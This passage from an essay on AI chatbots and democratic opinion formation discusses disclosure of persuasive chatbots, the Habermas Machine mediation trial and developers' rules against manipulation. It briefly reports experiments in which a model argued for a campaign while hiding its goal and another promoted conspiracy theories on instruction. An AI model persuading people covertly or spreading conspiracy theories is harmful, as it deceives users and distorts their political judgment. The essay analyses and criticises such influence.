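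The British result shows that, on these policies, about half of the chatbot's effect depended on people not knowing what it was doing, which is a good reason to require disclosure. It doesn't show that the influence was illegitimate or the resulting views wrong, particularly since the researchers had told the chatbot to use facts and evidence. It also doesn't show that the remaining 6 points of influence were legitimate, because people who know that a chatbot is selecting its facts still don't know which facts it has left out.

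Disclosure also has practical limits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people may get used to it and pay less attention, and that a chatbot's operator could misrepresent its purpose. They therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Elster discusses public debate as another way to improve how people form preferences. It is hard to argue in public for a policy on the grounds that it benefits you, and people who keep having to talk about the common good may come to care about it. He thinks this argument has some force but worries that people might only be bringing their beliefs into line with what they have said. He also points out that the people with time for political discussion are disproportionately privileged. AI could help with this problem by making discussion less time-consuming and easier to join.

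The best-known trial is of the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that politics should aim for rational agreement through open debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in small groups each wrote down their opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose a statement by combining the predicted rankings as if they were ballots. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

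The 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Opinions within groups also tended to converge. The successful statements included the minority's objections as well as the majority's position. The researchers found similar results in a virtual assembly representative of the UK population.

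This process has two advantages over a persuasive chatbot. The system has no instruction to favour either side, and everyone writes down an opinion before reading any of its output. Outsiders can therefore compare the final statement with the original opinions and see whose concerns are missing. But the system selects statements by predicting what people will endorse, so their endorsement is weak evidence that a statement is right, or even that it represents them well. Members might converge because they understand each other better, or because skilful wording has hidden their disagreement.

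Williams made a related objection to Habermas's ideal of a conversation free from improper power. He argued that even rational persuasion is a kind of power, and that nobody can specify in advance and in general which kinds are improper. An AI mediator has some of this power because it chooses which points count as common ground. Researchers could estimate how much this matters by giving the same opinions to mediators from several companies and randomly assigning groups to them. If groups with similar starting opinions reached different conclusions, the choice of mediator would be affecting the result. Similar conclusions across all the groups wouldn't rule out a bias that the mediators share.

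AI can also play a smaller part. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues had people discuss gun control online with someone who disagreed with them, while an AI suggested more considerate ways to phrase their messages. The conversations improved, but people's views on gun policy didn't shift. This is reassuring if the aim is to improve how people argue without changing what they conclude.

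### What developers tell their models

The constitution Anthropic published for its AI model Claude in January 2026 contains something close to Williams's test. Anthropic tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, it should treat that as a warning sign. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society.

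OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, puts more emphasis on balance. It tells them not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, and it counts selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts as steering. It allows general political persuasion when someone asks for it, but not content that manipulates a particular person or group by exploiting their characteristics.

The two approaches have different weaknesses. A user might not be upset to learn that a chatbot gave her only one side, especially if she now agrees with that side, so a rule about balance is useful there. But a chatbot can cover both sides fairly and still flatter someone into a decision. Asking whether it could comfortably disclose what it was doing is more likely to reveal that. Both companies can apply these rules without knowing which views a user ought to end up with.

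Both documents offer less protection when the agenda is someone else's. The companies let businesses that build on their models keep their instructions confidential, though Anthropic forbids them to use Claude to deceive users in ways that harm those users. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra argued for a campaign under instructions to hide its goal. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. So the written rules are a useful standard for judging a model's behaviour, but weak evidence of how it will behave.

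### Who decides which procedures are fair

The main objection to judging opinions by how they formed is that AI could also change people's ideas about which procedures are fair. This is the circularity argument applied to procedures. Suppose that in ten years, chatbots have convinced the housing town's residents that a chatbot's summary of their views is as good as a public meeting, and that it is unreasonable to ask who wrote the chatbot's instructions. The residents could then learn exactly how a chatbot had influenced them and see nothing wrong with it. This could happen without anyone planning it, because people might get used to hidden persuasion, as many have got used to targeted advertising.

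The town could choose its rules in advance. In January, before the chatbot arrives, the council could require anyone who runs a persuasive chatbot to disclose who pays for it and what its instructions are. In June it could check whether the company had complied, whatever residents thought of the rule by then. This is probably the most practical protection, but it has the same drawback as letting original Bob judge everything, since the early rules may be bad. A town that fixed its procedures in 1900 might have excluded women from its meetings. The council could allow changes to the rules, but only after a long delay and a debate without chatbots.

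Another reply is that people who disagree about the flats may still agree about procedures. A resident who doesn't mind that a chatbot secretly argued for the flats can ask herself whether she would accept one that secretly argued against them. If she wouldn't, she is excusing the method because she likes the result. This check works if the chatbot changed only her view of the flats, but it can fail if the chatbot made her comfortable with secret persuasion in general.

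Williams's principle can also apply to the procedures themselves. If residents accept chatbots as advisers on town planning because chatbots persuaded them to, that acceptance doesn't justify the arrangement. This is plausible, since participants in Costello and colleagues' study trusted AI more after it had promoted a conspiracy theory to them. In theory, this seems the best of the replies, because it doesn't require a fixed list of fair procedures. But the town would need evidence that chatbots had caused the acceptance, which again requires early records or a comparison with a town that chatbots haven't reached.
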